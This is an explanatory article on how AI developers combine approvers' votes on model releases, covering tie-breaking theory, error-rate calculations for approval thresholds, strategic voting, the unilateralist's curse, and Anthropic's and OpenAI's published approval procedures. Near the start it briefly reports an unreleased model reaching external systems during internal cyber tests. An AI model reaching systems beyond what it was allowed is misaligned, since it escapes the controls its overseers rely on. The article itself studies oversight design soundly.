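# Voting and tie-breaking rules for approving the release of AI models

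## Who approves a model release, and what happens when they disagree

Before an AI developer releases a new model, one or more people have to approve it. At a small company that may be a single person, but at the largest developers several people and bodies take part, and they sometimes interpret the same test results differently. An approval rule combines their answers into one decision by specifying whose answers count, how many must agree, and what happens if too few do. These rules are part of social choice theory, the study of procedures for making group decisions, which dates back to the eighteenth century and also covers juries and elections.

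### The decisions and the parties

A *release decision* is a decision to make a new, updated or retrained model available, widely or to a limited group. The people deciding can also hold the model back, pause its training or send it back for retraining. In practice, a company may face several of these choices close together, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did in the late summer of 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests in August, and the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met the higher of its two danger thresholds for cybersecurity,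 and that release would require stronger safeguards.

The chief executive usually has a say in whether to release a model, and a senior safety officer may too. An internal safety group reviews the tests, and a committee of the board of directors may oversee the result. Outside the company, a partner that hosts or sells the model may have rights over its launch, and a government may ask to test the model first or may have the legal power to stop the launch. Some outsiders have a say over only one step. For example, since April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, approve the choice of external reviewers for the company's risk reports.

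These parties hold different kinds of power. An *approver* is a person or body whose yes or no counts in the decision. Where approvers vote, the *threshold* is the number of approvals that release needs, such as two of three. Someone with a veto can stop the release whatever the count. *Two-key approval* gives a veto to each of two named approvers, and Anthropic's procedure is the main AI example. An adviser has neither a vote nor a veto. A *final decider* may decide whatever the others recommend, so a chief executive with that role can release a model even if five advisers oppose it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, is an adviser in this sense. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend anything from deployment to further evaluation, and the company's leadership decides.

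Giving a body a formal vote does not by itself make its decisions binding. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) concluded that a contract can bind a company to an external ethics board's decisions, but that the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for the breach. They thought legally binding decisions would be very difficult, if not impossible, for a board inside the company. Its members can still go public or resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced Taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them.

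### Two ways to be wrong

Approvers vote on whether a model is safe enough to release, a question that tests help with but do not settle. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. It describes deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and attributes this to the speed of technical change. Two competent, careful approvers can therefore study the same evidence and reach opposite answers.

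A *wrong release* puts out a model that is not safe enough, and a *wrong hold* keeps back one that is. The harms that OpenAI's framework addresses include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When a hold is wrong, users lose access to a model that was safe enough to release, and the developer loses revenue and perhaps its place in the market.

Holding a release may also reduce safety. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic earns its money by releasing models, and it says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument also applies more to a long pause in development than to a few weeks' delay to one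 model, but it is still a reason not to assume that every hold is harmless.

Wrongly releasing a model and wrongly holding it back may not be equally serious errors. A company can end a hold later, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once outsiders have copied them. At any threshold, requiring more approvals from the same people makes a wrong release less likely but a wrong hold more likely.

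### What counts as a majority

Among people with real votes, "a majority" can mean different things. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six. If the rule counts only those present and seven attend, four members can approve a release. A *quorum*, the minimum number who must take part, limits how few votes can be enough. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a natural quorum is the number of members who could form a majority, which here is six, but if only six attend, four votes are still enough.

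Members may abstain because they lack information or disapprove too mildly to vote against a release, and Schuett and colleagues hold that a member with a conflict of interest must abstain. The effect of an abstention depends on the voting rule. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) distinguishes simple majority rule (more votes for than against) from absolute majority rule (support from more than half of all voters). If four of ten approvers vote for release, three vote against and three abstain, the release is approved under simple majority rule but not under absolute majority rule, where abstentions have the same effect as votes against. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, decides by a majority of the members present and forbids abstention when it deliberates on cases.

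Schuett and colleagues warn that if the required majority or quorum is too high, a board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which could bias it towards inaction. They support this with reasoning and not measurement, but a higher threshold is harder to meet. The effect of inaction depends on the motion. If the board votes on whether to release a model, failing to agree leaves the model unreleased, so a high threshold protects against wrong release. If it votes on whether to stop a scheduled launch, failing to agree lets the model go out, so a high threshold makes wrong release more likely.

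### Why a tie needs a rule of its own

A *split* is any outcome in which the approvers disagree. A majority rule can settle most splits, such as a 3–1 vote, where the three win. A *tie* is a split with equal numbers for and against, and better drafting cannot remove the underlying problem. With an even number of voters and two options, no rule can treat all voters alike, treat both options alike and always give a definite answer without using chance.

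When four approvers split evenly, no rule can choose between release and hold while treating the voters alike and the options alike. Suppose the chief executive and the head of product vote to release, the safety officer and the head of security vote to hold, and the rule gives "release". Now let all four switch their votes. If the rule treats the options alike, reversing every vote must change the answer to "hold". But the count is still two to two, and if the rule treats the voters alike, only the count matters, so the answer must stay "release". The two requirements contradict each other, and starting from "hold" leads to the same contradiction.

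Let f(k) be the decision when k of n approvers vote for release. The decision can depend on k alone because the rule treats voters equally (anonymity). Treating the two options equally (neutrality) requires f(n − k) to be the opposite of f(k). When n is even, k can equal n/2, and f(n/2) would have to be its own opposite, which is impossible if the rule must always pick one winner (resolvability). When n is odd, there is no such k, and simple majority rule meets all three conditions. In *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, Xia (2022) gives the proof for two voters and calls the result the ANR impossibility, after the initials of the three conditions.

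May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that has four properties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes them, the rule works for every combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats options equally, and responds positively to votes, so that one approver changing sides is enough to break a tie. May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule, but it allows a tie as an outcome. That may be acceptable in an election, but not for a company with a launch date, because on that date the model is either released or not.

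An odd number of approvers prevents ties when there are only two options and every approver votes. But a board of five is left with four voters, who can split evenly, when a member resigns, falls ill or has a conflict of interest. If there are only two approvers, they can tie even when both vote. With more than two options, an odd number of voters can also tie.

The economist Hervé Moulin found in 1983 that when n voters each rank m options, a rule can meet all the demands unless m is a sum of divisors of n larger than 1, with repeats allowed. With two options, the only such sum is 2, so no rule works when n is even. With three options, say release, limited release and hold, the only sum is 3, so no rule works when n is a multiple of three. Adding "retrain" makes four options, and since 4 is also 2 + 2, no rule works for any even number of approvers. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*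 (Feys, 2026) states a stricter condition, that n must have no divisor from 2 to m. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) makes clear that this condition applies to rules that must also never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option. With two options, the two conditions are the same.

Three approvers choosing among three options can deadlock under majority voting. Suppose one ranks full release first, then limited release, then hold. Another ranks limited release first, then hold, then full release. The last ranks hold first, then full release, then limited release. Two of the three prefer full release to limited release, two prefer limited release to hold, and two prefer hold to full release, so no option beats both of the others. The last ranking is strange, though, because someone who most wants to hold a model back would normally prefer a limited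 release to a full one. This kind of deadlock is therefore probably less common in release decisions than it would be if every ranking were equally likely.

### The ways out

The proof assumes that voters are equal, options are equal, the votes alone determine the answer without chance, and the group has to produce that answer itself. A designer can drop these assumptions, and each of the usual remedies for a tie drops one. Feys proved more generally that any rule that always separates tied contestants has to use something outside the record, such as a coin flip, alphabetical order or a seeding fixed beforehand.

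A *casting vote* breaks a tie, but it makes the voters unequal. It usually belongs to the chair, who may have it instead of an ordinary vote or in addition to one. If the chair is one of the four approvers, every 2–2 tie goes the chair's way. If the chair and an opponent then swapped votes, the result would change even though the count would still be 2–2.

A *default outcome*, which applies when the approvers do not reach the required agreement, favors one option over the other. If there are four approvers and a tie means hold, release needs three votes and a hold needs only two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such rules with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial and allows that the bias may be justifiable. The comparison seems apt for model releases, because treating the options equally is much less natural when choosing between waiting and doing something irreversible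 than when choosing between two candidates for office.

Breaking a tie by lottery treats voters and options equally, in the sense that both sides have the same chance of winning. Miller notes that a coin flip preserves generalized versions of both conditions. However, the same votes on the same evidence could lead to release one time and a hold the next.

*Escalation* passes an unresolved split to a higher body. Feys describes how, after a 2010 Wimbledon match ran to 70–68 in the final set, the organizers capped the set at 12–12 and added a short playoff. Feys thinks this only moved the arbitrariness elsewhere, since nothing in the match up to 12–12 determines who wins the playoff. The same objection can be made to escalation, and a higher body with an even number of members can also tie. However, a board committee may have information or duties that the original approvers lacked, in which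 case its decision would be less arbitrary than a coin toss. Escalation must still end with a body that cannot tie, or with one of the other remedies.

A developer with no written tie-breaking rule still has one in practice. If staff need agreement to launch, a tie blocks the release. If the launch goes ahead unless there is a decision to stop it, a tie allows the release. If neither default is clear, whoever controls the launch effectively has the casting vote.

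### What developers publish about the count

OpenAI publishes more about who takes part in release decisions than about how their views are combined. Its Frontier Governance Framework names the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. It contains no vote count, quorum or tie-breaking rule for release. Under the framework, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but that sentence does not name who approves it.

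The framework refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety rules, for details of deployment governance. Under those rules, the advisory group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and the board committee oversees the process. This order of authority settles disagreements between levels, but a company needs another rule for disagreements within a level, such as when an advisory group splits 3–3 over what to recommend.

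These documents also change quickly, so an account of either company's approval rule may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July of the same year. The last, version 3.4, took effect on July 8.

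## Choosing how many approvals to require

OpenAI's published rules don't give a vote count for release, so they are little help in choosing a threshold. The usual method is to start with how often individual approvers are wrong, work out how often each threshold would lead to a model being wrongly released or wrongly held back, and then compare thresholds by how much harm those errors would do.

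### From individual errors to group errors

Suppose n approvers each examine a model, and release needs at least k approvals. Let u be the probability that an approver votes to release an unsafe model, and s the probability that an approver votes to release a safe one. If approvers make their mistakes independently, the number of approvals follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. So:

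P(wrong release) = Σ C(n, j) × u^j × (1 − u)^(n − j), summing from j = k to j = n

P(wrong hold) = 1 − Σ C(n, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(n − j), summing over the same range

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j approvers out of n.

If three approvers judge independently, each might approve an unsafe model with probability u = 0.2 and a safe model with probability s = 0.8. Under a two-of-three rule, an unsafe model is then released if exactly two approvers misjudge it (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.008), a total chance of 10.4%. The chance of wrongly holding back a safe model is the same.

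With two approvers, requiring both to approve cuts wrong releases from 20% to 4% but raises wrong holds from 20% to 36%. Letting either one approve reverses those figures. With three approvers, requiring two approvals brings both error rates below 20%. Requiring all three approvals lets through fewer than 1% of unsafe models but holds back almost half of the safe ones.

### What the errors cost

The best rule depends on how many candidate models are unsafe and on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose that 5% of candidates are unsafe, that a wrong hold costs 1 and that a wrong release costs C. The average loss per candidate is then:

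L = 0.05 × C × P(wrong release) + 0.95 × P(wrong hold)

These numbers are only illustrative. The first two rows of the table show what would happen with no approvers at all.

| Rule | Wrong release | Wrong hold | Loss if C = 100 | Loss if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100% | 0% | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Hold everything | 0% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One approver | 20% | 20% | 1.19 | 0.29 |
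| Either of two | 36% | 4% | 1.84 | 0.22 |
| Both of two | 4% | 36% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 48.8% | 0.50 | 0.47 |

If a wrong release counts as a loss of 100, requiring all three approvals gives the lowest overall loss, and relying on a single approver is worse than never releasing anything. If it counts as a loss of 10, requiring two of three is clearly best, and requiring all three is barely better than releasing every model unreviewed.

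The two three-person rules lead to different decisions only when the approvers split 2–1, so which rule is better depends on whether the group should release a model after that vote. Before anyone votes, the odds that a model is safe are 19 to 1. A yes vote is four times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and a no vote is four times as likely for an unsafe model. In a 2–1 vote, the no cancels one yes, and the other yes raises the odds of safety to 76 to 1. The group should release at those odds only if a wrong release is less than 76 times as bad as a wrong hold. It should therefore release on a 2–1 vote if a wrong release is 10 times as bad, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

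The same reasoning gives the best threshold for three such approvers for any value of C. Requiring one approval is best if C is below 4.75, two if it is between 4.75 and 76, and all three if it is between 76 and 1,216. Above 1,216, even a 3–0 vote is too weak to justify a release, and the developer needs more approvers or better tests.

A ratio of 100 could mean that each unsafe release does an average of $1 billion in harm and each wrong hold does $10 million. A few weeks' delay could plausibly cost a large developer more than $10 million in sales, which would lower the ratio, while a catastrophe with many deaths would raise it. Outsiders would suffer much of the harm from an unsafe release, so an approver who counts only the company's losses will tend to favor a lower threshold than one who counts everybody's, even if they agree about the evidence.

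The result also depends on the other two assumptions. If only 1% of candidates were unsafe, three of three would become the better rule once releasing an unsafe model was 396 times as bad as holding back a safe one, instead of 76 times. If the approvers were wrong 10% of the time instead of 20%, the switch would come at 171 times. In both cases, two of three would be the better rule if releasing an unsafe model were 100 times as bad. A developer makes few major release decisions and may never learn whether a model it held back was safe, so its estimates of these rates will be rough. The calculation is therefore better for ruling out bad thresholds than for choosing between two close ones.

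### Where this analysis comes from

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to majority votes between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each approver is right 80% of the time, a majority is right 89.6% of the time with three approvers, 94.2% with five and 96.7% with seven.

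In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable, but they argue that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. They also find a tension between independence and competence. For example, approvers who all study the same test report become better informed but may share its mistakes, and shared errors make every figure in the table less reliable.

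Condorcet's theorem covers only majority voting and does not weigh one error against the other. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) use the binomial formula above to study other approval thresholds and weigh the two errors for organizations that choose projects. They summarize the pool of candidates with β, the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones if the organization accepts everything. In the release example, β is about 5.3 when the loss from a wrong release is 100 and about 0.53 when it is 10. Releasing every model in a pool can therefore do more harm than good even if 95% of them are safe, provided the other 5% are dangerous enough.

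Sah and Stiglitz proved that the best threshold rises as β rises. If approvers are equally prone to both errors, a simple majority is best when β is 1, and the best threshold is never less than a majority when β is higher. They also found that the threshold should rise with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added. Unanimity is therefore harder to defend in larger groups. With five approvers, and if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, requiring four approvals gives a loss of 0.28. Requiring all five gives 0.64 because it holds back two-thirds of the safe models. Requiring four of five also has lower rates of both errors than requiring three of three.

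Sah and Stiglitz compared committees, where everyone reviews every project, with two ways of reviewing in sequence. In a *hierarchy*, a project moves up only if each level approves it, so the final decision is the same as under unanimity. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, and a project that one unit rejects can go to another. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) had already compared these two forms and showed how an organization's structure affects the way individual errors add up. Reviewing in sequence saves work because a hierarchy can stop at the first rejection. With three levels and the error rates above, it would average about 2.4 reviews per model instead of three. But sequential review takes longer than a committee whose members work at the same time, and Sah and Stiglitz note that a delay can reduce a project's value if competitors act first.

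Their model keeps each reviewer's error rate fixed as a developer adds approvers, which may be too optimistic. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board's work. At a cost of 100, requiring three of three approvals is slightly better than requiring two of two, with a loss of 0.50 against 0.54. But if adding the third approver raised every reviewer's error rate from 20% to 25%, the loss would rise to 0.63, which is worse than with two approvers.

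A charter usually states a special majority as a proportion, such as two-thirds. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, argues that this is the wrong measure if the aim is to get the answer right. If jurors are equally good at recognizing guilt and innocence, each vote for conviction cancels one against, and only the difference between the two sides counts. A 507–493 vote, with a lead of 14, is then stronger evidence than a 12–0 vote. For approvers who are right with probability p, when a share q of models is unsafe, List's formula gives the lead that release needs:

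m ≥ ln(C × q / (1 − q)) / ln(p / (1 − p))

In the example, the required lead is 1.2 votes at a cost of 100 and −0.46 at a cost of 10. Three approvers can produce a lead of one or three but not two, so at the higher cost all three must approve. Three approvals out of four, or four out of six, give a lead of two, which is enough. A committee that expects its size to change could therefore require a lead of at least two votes instead of a percentage.

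List's result no longer holds if approvers are better at recognizing one kind of model than the other. Suppose they nearly always approve safe models but often miss dangerous ones. A no vote is then stronger evidence than a yes vote, so one no longer cancels the other. The same lead of yes votes over no votes becomes weaker evidence of safety as the group gets larger, because a larger group with that lead has more no votes. This may be realistic for AI, since a test can fail to reveal an ability that a model has.

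Two decades before List, Nitzan and Paroush justified special majorities in *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) as a way to be right more often, as well as to protect minorities. The essay gives the best special majority as a function of the bias toward the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the group. In *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997), Ben-Yashar and Nitzan showed that when committee members differ in ability, the best rule is a weighted vote with a quota. By the usual weighting, an approver who is right 90% of the time should count about 1.6 times as much as one who is right 80% of the time. Few developers could measure such a difference reliably, which is one reason to keep votes equal.

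### When approvers reason about each other's votes

All the figures so far are for approvers who vote as their own evidence suggests. With such approvers, requiring unanimity protects strongly against wrong release but causes many wrong holds. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, the economist Timothy Feddersen says that jurors who voted this way under a unanimity rule would similarly acquit almost all guilty defendants. Twelve independent jurors who each recognize guilt 80% of the time would convict only 7% of guilty defendants.

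*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who take each other's votes into account. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts can therefore reason that if their vote matters, everyone else must have seen signs of guilt, and that so much evidence probably outweighs one person's doubts. So the juror votes to convict. But all the jurors can reason this way, and if they do, a unanimous vote no longer shows that they all saw signs of guilt. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) reports that honest voting under unanimity is never an equilibrium in this model, meaning that some juror can always do better by not voting honestly. The resulting behavior convicts more innocent people and acquits more guilty ones.

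The release example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose three approvers must all agree and a wrong release counts as a loss of 10. An approver who sees signs of danger can change the outcome only if the other two approve. If those two vote honestly, their approvals put the odds that the model is safe at 76 to 1, even after counting the bad sign, so the approver should vote for release. In the equilibrium where all three use the same strategy, an approver who sees signs of danger votes yes about 53% of the time. Compared with honest voting under the same rule, wrong releases rise from 0.8% to 24%, and wrong holds fall from 49% to 26%. Both equilibrium error rates are more than twice the 10.4% that honest voters would achieve if only two of the three approvals were required.

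At a cost of 100, odds of 76 to 1 are too low to justify a yes vote, so the approver should vote no, and honest voting is an equilibrium. If the rule also required a fourth approver, one bad sign against three good ones would leave odds of 304 to 1, and voting yes despite the bad sign would make sense again.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, describe Austen-Smith and Banks's result that equally able voters with the same aims have no reason to vote against their own evidence if and only if the threshold is the best one for honest voters. On this account, members vote strategically because the threshold is set wrongly. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, add that the best threshold is the same whether members vote strategically, honestly or in a mixture of the two, even if their abilities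 differ. A designer can then choose a threshold as if everyone will vote honestly. This result does not hold if members can decide how sure they need to be before voting yes, as real approvers can.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports an experiment with groups of three and six, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to their theory, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule did. This is some evidence that requiring unanimity helps prevent wrongly releasing a model, though the subjects were not specialists deciding about a dangerous technology.

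Approvers can vote this way without knowing any game theory. Someone who thinks "the security team has already checked this, so my worry is probably nothing" is making much the same inference. A developer could reduce the problem by asking approvers to write down their findings before they learn how others will vote.

Coughlan defends unanimity using a jury model that includes mistrials and communication between jurors, as in real trials. When mistrials are possible, a lone dissenter causes a new trial instead of an acquittal, so an honest vote to acquit does less harm if the defendant is guilty. For AI model releases, the equivalent would be a rule that requires more tests after a split decision.

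Discussion can have an even larger effect. If three approvers share their findings honestly and agree about the costs, they will agree about what to do. At a cost of 10, they would all vote to release after hearing two good findings and one bad one, so a three-of-three rule would have the same error rates as two of three. At a cost of 100, they would all vote to hold on the same findings. The number of approvals required would hardly matter in either case, because the approvers would have combined their evidence before voting.

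Sharing findings works less well when approvers disagree about how bad a mistake would be. Unanimity gives the most cautious approver the most power, which can give the others a reason to withhold evidence that this approver needs. Suppose one approver rates the harm from a wrong release at 100, the other two rate it at 10, and one of those two has the only bad finding. Sharing it would lead the cautious approver to block a release that the other two favor. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also mention more ordinary obstacles, such as reluctance to express an unpopular view and the influence of experienced or eloquent members over newer ones.

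Angere, Olsson and Genot simulated juries that deliberate, and valued their verdicts using a measure that accounts for the asymmetry between the two errors. Their results favor a simple majority over any stricter requirement and show little benefit from having more than 12 to 15 jurors. This is evidence against requiring unanimity, but a simulation's results depend on how it models deliberation and how much weight it gives each error. The table shows how much the weights can matter.

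Outside pressure can also produce a unanimous yes. *When Consensus Acquits* analyzes courts in which someone may have captured the judges, for instance by bribery or intimidation. When the vote is unanimous, an honest court looks almost the same as a captured one, so under the paper's best rule a unanimous vote to convict leads to acquittal. The paper presents the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, as having such a rule. It would be strange to hold a model back because everyone thought it safe, but unanimous approval is weaker evidence than the formula implies if all the approvers report to an executive who has already announced a launch date.

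### When several developers can each release alone

A developer's threshold governs only its own releases. If several developers have similar models and any of them can release without the others, the industry as a whole has a one-of-n rule, whatever each company does internally. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Similarly, the developer that releases alone is the one with the most favorable estimate, which is likely to be too favorable.

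In one model, each of N parties wants to act only if the action would do good overall. Each party estimates the action's true value, V, with an independent random error. If V is negative and each party has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance of a wrong action is then about 50% with four parties and 58% with five, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

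Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought one or two dozen wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose four developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each uses a two-of-three rule with the approvers from the earlier example. Each developer has a 10.4% chance of wrongly releasing its model, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 36%. If they all required three approvals out of three, that chance would be 3%. A threshold that looks too strict for a single developer may therefore be reasonable for a developer with several close rivals, at least if they all adopt it.

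The model assumes that an action's value is the same whoever takes it. This fits publishing a dangerous method or model weights that anyone can download, because one release is enough to do the harm. It fits less well when one developer offers an AI model with strong safeguards and another offers it with weak ones. The model also assumes that developers' errors are independent, but developers that rely on similar tests may all make the same mistake.

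Vetoes cause the same problem in reverse. If every member of a group can block an action, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the group blocks too many good actions. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. For the same reason, requiring all three approvals in the release example holds back 48.8% of safe models.

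*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, disputes the general lesson that people draw from the model and observes that they tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The objection has some merit, because Bostrom and colleagues find that many independent parties do no harm when an action is good, since somebody will probably take it. The disagreement is partly about how bad the bad actions are. If a wrong release causes a loss of 10, the average loss with four independent developers is 0.18, only a little more than the 0.15 for a single developer under the same two-of-three rule. If a wrong release causes a loss of 100, the average loss rises from 0.62 with one developer to 1.78 with four.

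Bostrom and colleagues propose that parties in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and discuss several ways to do so. Sharing evidence is the simplest, but developers may not want to give rivals commercially valuable or dangerous information. Each party could also demand a more favorable estimate before acting. When true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best cutoff is roughly zero for a single party, 0.54 for each of two parties, and 1 for each of four.

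An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), shows that a much cruder remedy works nearly as well. If everyone lets the tallest person decide, the group no longer leans toward action, because only one estimate counts. But the tallest person may have poor judgment, and nobody is likely to accept such a rule. The paper suggests deferring instead to laws or customs that assign the decision to an individual or institution.

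These remedies depend on the other parties adopting them too. If one of the four developers in the example stopped releasing models altogether while the other three kept their two-of-three rules, the chance that somebody would release the unsafe model would fall only from 36% to 28%.

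## Requiring two parties to agree

Two-key approval requires two yes votes, as a threshold of two does, but it specifies who must cast them. If any two of five senior staff can approve a release, one of them who wants to launch needs the support of only one of the other four. Either the chief executive or the head of safety can block the release if both must approve it, even if everyone else at the company supports it.

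If each approver is wrong 20% of the time, as in the earlier examples, requiring any two approvals out of five releases 26% of unsafe models and holds back fewer than 1% of safe ones. Requiring approval from two named people releases 4% of unsafe models and holds back 36% of safe ones. A policy that requires "two senior approvals" without naming anyone can therefore let through more unsafe models than a single named approver would.

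Naming the approvers also lets a company choose people who know different things. The approvers can come from different organizations. Microsoft and OpenAI once ran a joint safety board, and a government can also be an approver. But named people fall ill and go on holiday. If two approvers are each independently unavailable 10% of the time, at least one is missing 19% of the time, so the rule needs to include deputies and a way to choose them.

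Either of the two approvers can hold a model back. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). On the most natural reading of Anthropic's approval procedure, Amodei's refusal alone would have been enough to stop those releases.

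### Anthropic's procedure

The procedure is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company still listed as the latest version on December 2, 2026. It centers on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft the report, and the company then collects criticism from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. Everything goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it.

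A Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, so one approval can support several releases. If Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis for that model, but the policy does not specify who approves the analysis. The RSO's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so the RSO should still have a role in the decision. The policy has no similar list for the chief executive.

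The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the argument that the company's own models add relatively little danger, given the danger other developers' models already pose. For example, if a rival already sells a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar model would make little difference, even if the overall danger was high. If several developers each make this argument by pointing to the others, together they can release a set of models that none of them would call safe. This is a good reason to consult people outside management before accepting the argument.

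The policy does not define "a major role" or say who decides whether the analysis has played one. Since the RSO makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, management can probably decide whether the board and the trust get a veto. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar problem. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. They suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval for every model above a certain capability level. Someone would still have to judge the model's capabilities, but management could no longer avoid the board by relying on a different argument.

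The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Both are asked to approve the report, so presumably one refusal leaves it unapproved. But the policy does not explicitly require the release to wait in that case, and it provides neither escalation nor a casting vote. The two officers inform the board and the trust after approving a report, so neither body need hear of a dispute that ends without approval. The RSO also has the power to interpret the policy, and so would be judging what it requires while in a dispute with the person who runs the company.

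If the chief executive released a model despite the RSO's refusal, staff could report a breach of the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate such reports, update the board on them every quarter, and notify it promptly if an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. The model might have been in use for weeks before the board was told.

The board and the trust now have a veto over one kind of argument, but they no longer get advance notice of ordinary decisions. Anthropic created the RSO's post in the first version of the policy, in September 2023. Version 2.0, in October 2024, expanded the officer's duties and dropped advance board approval of tests, because the most accurate tests changed too often. Under that version, the two officers had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust before acting on it. The rewrite of February 2026 introduced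 Risk Reports and removed the implied commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. An April update let the trust request an external review of a report. Under Version 3.4, the officers need only share a decision to deploy promptly after approving the Risk Report.

Anthropic requires only one party's judgment, rather than two, to classify a Risk Report as significantly redacted. The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the trust can each make that judgment if they think the public version leaves out too much for readers to assess the report. If the report also covers models that can automate AI research, the company must then get an external review. Letting one party trigger this scrutiny seems right, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than an unnecessary hold.

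### Who chooses the key-holders

A veto is weaker if the person it might block can dismiss the person who holds it. In a Delaware corporation like Anthropic, the board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for a proposed sale of shares to the public, sets out who controls the board.

| Key-holder | What the holder can block | Who chooses the holder |
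|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Any Risk Report, and the plans that follow from it | Normally the board |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Any Risk Report, and the plans that follow from it | Not specified in the policy |
| Board | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | The trust elects a majority; after the share sale, the co-founders' votes will normally decide the rest |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | The serving trustees |

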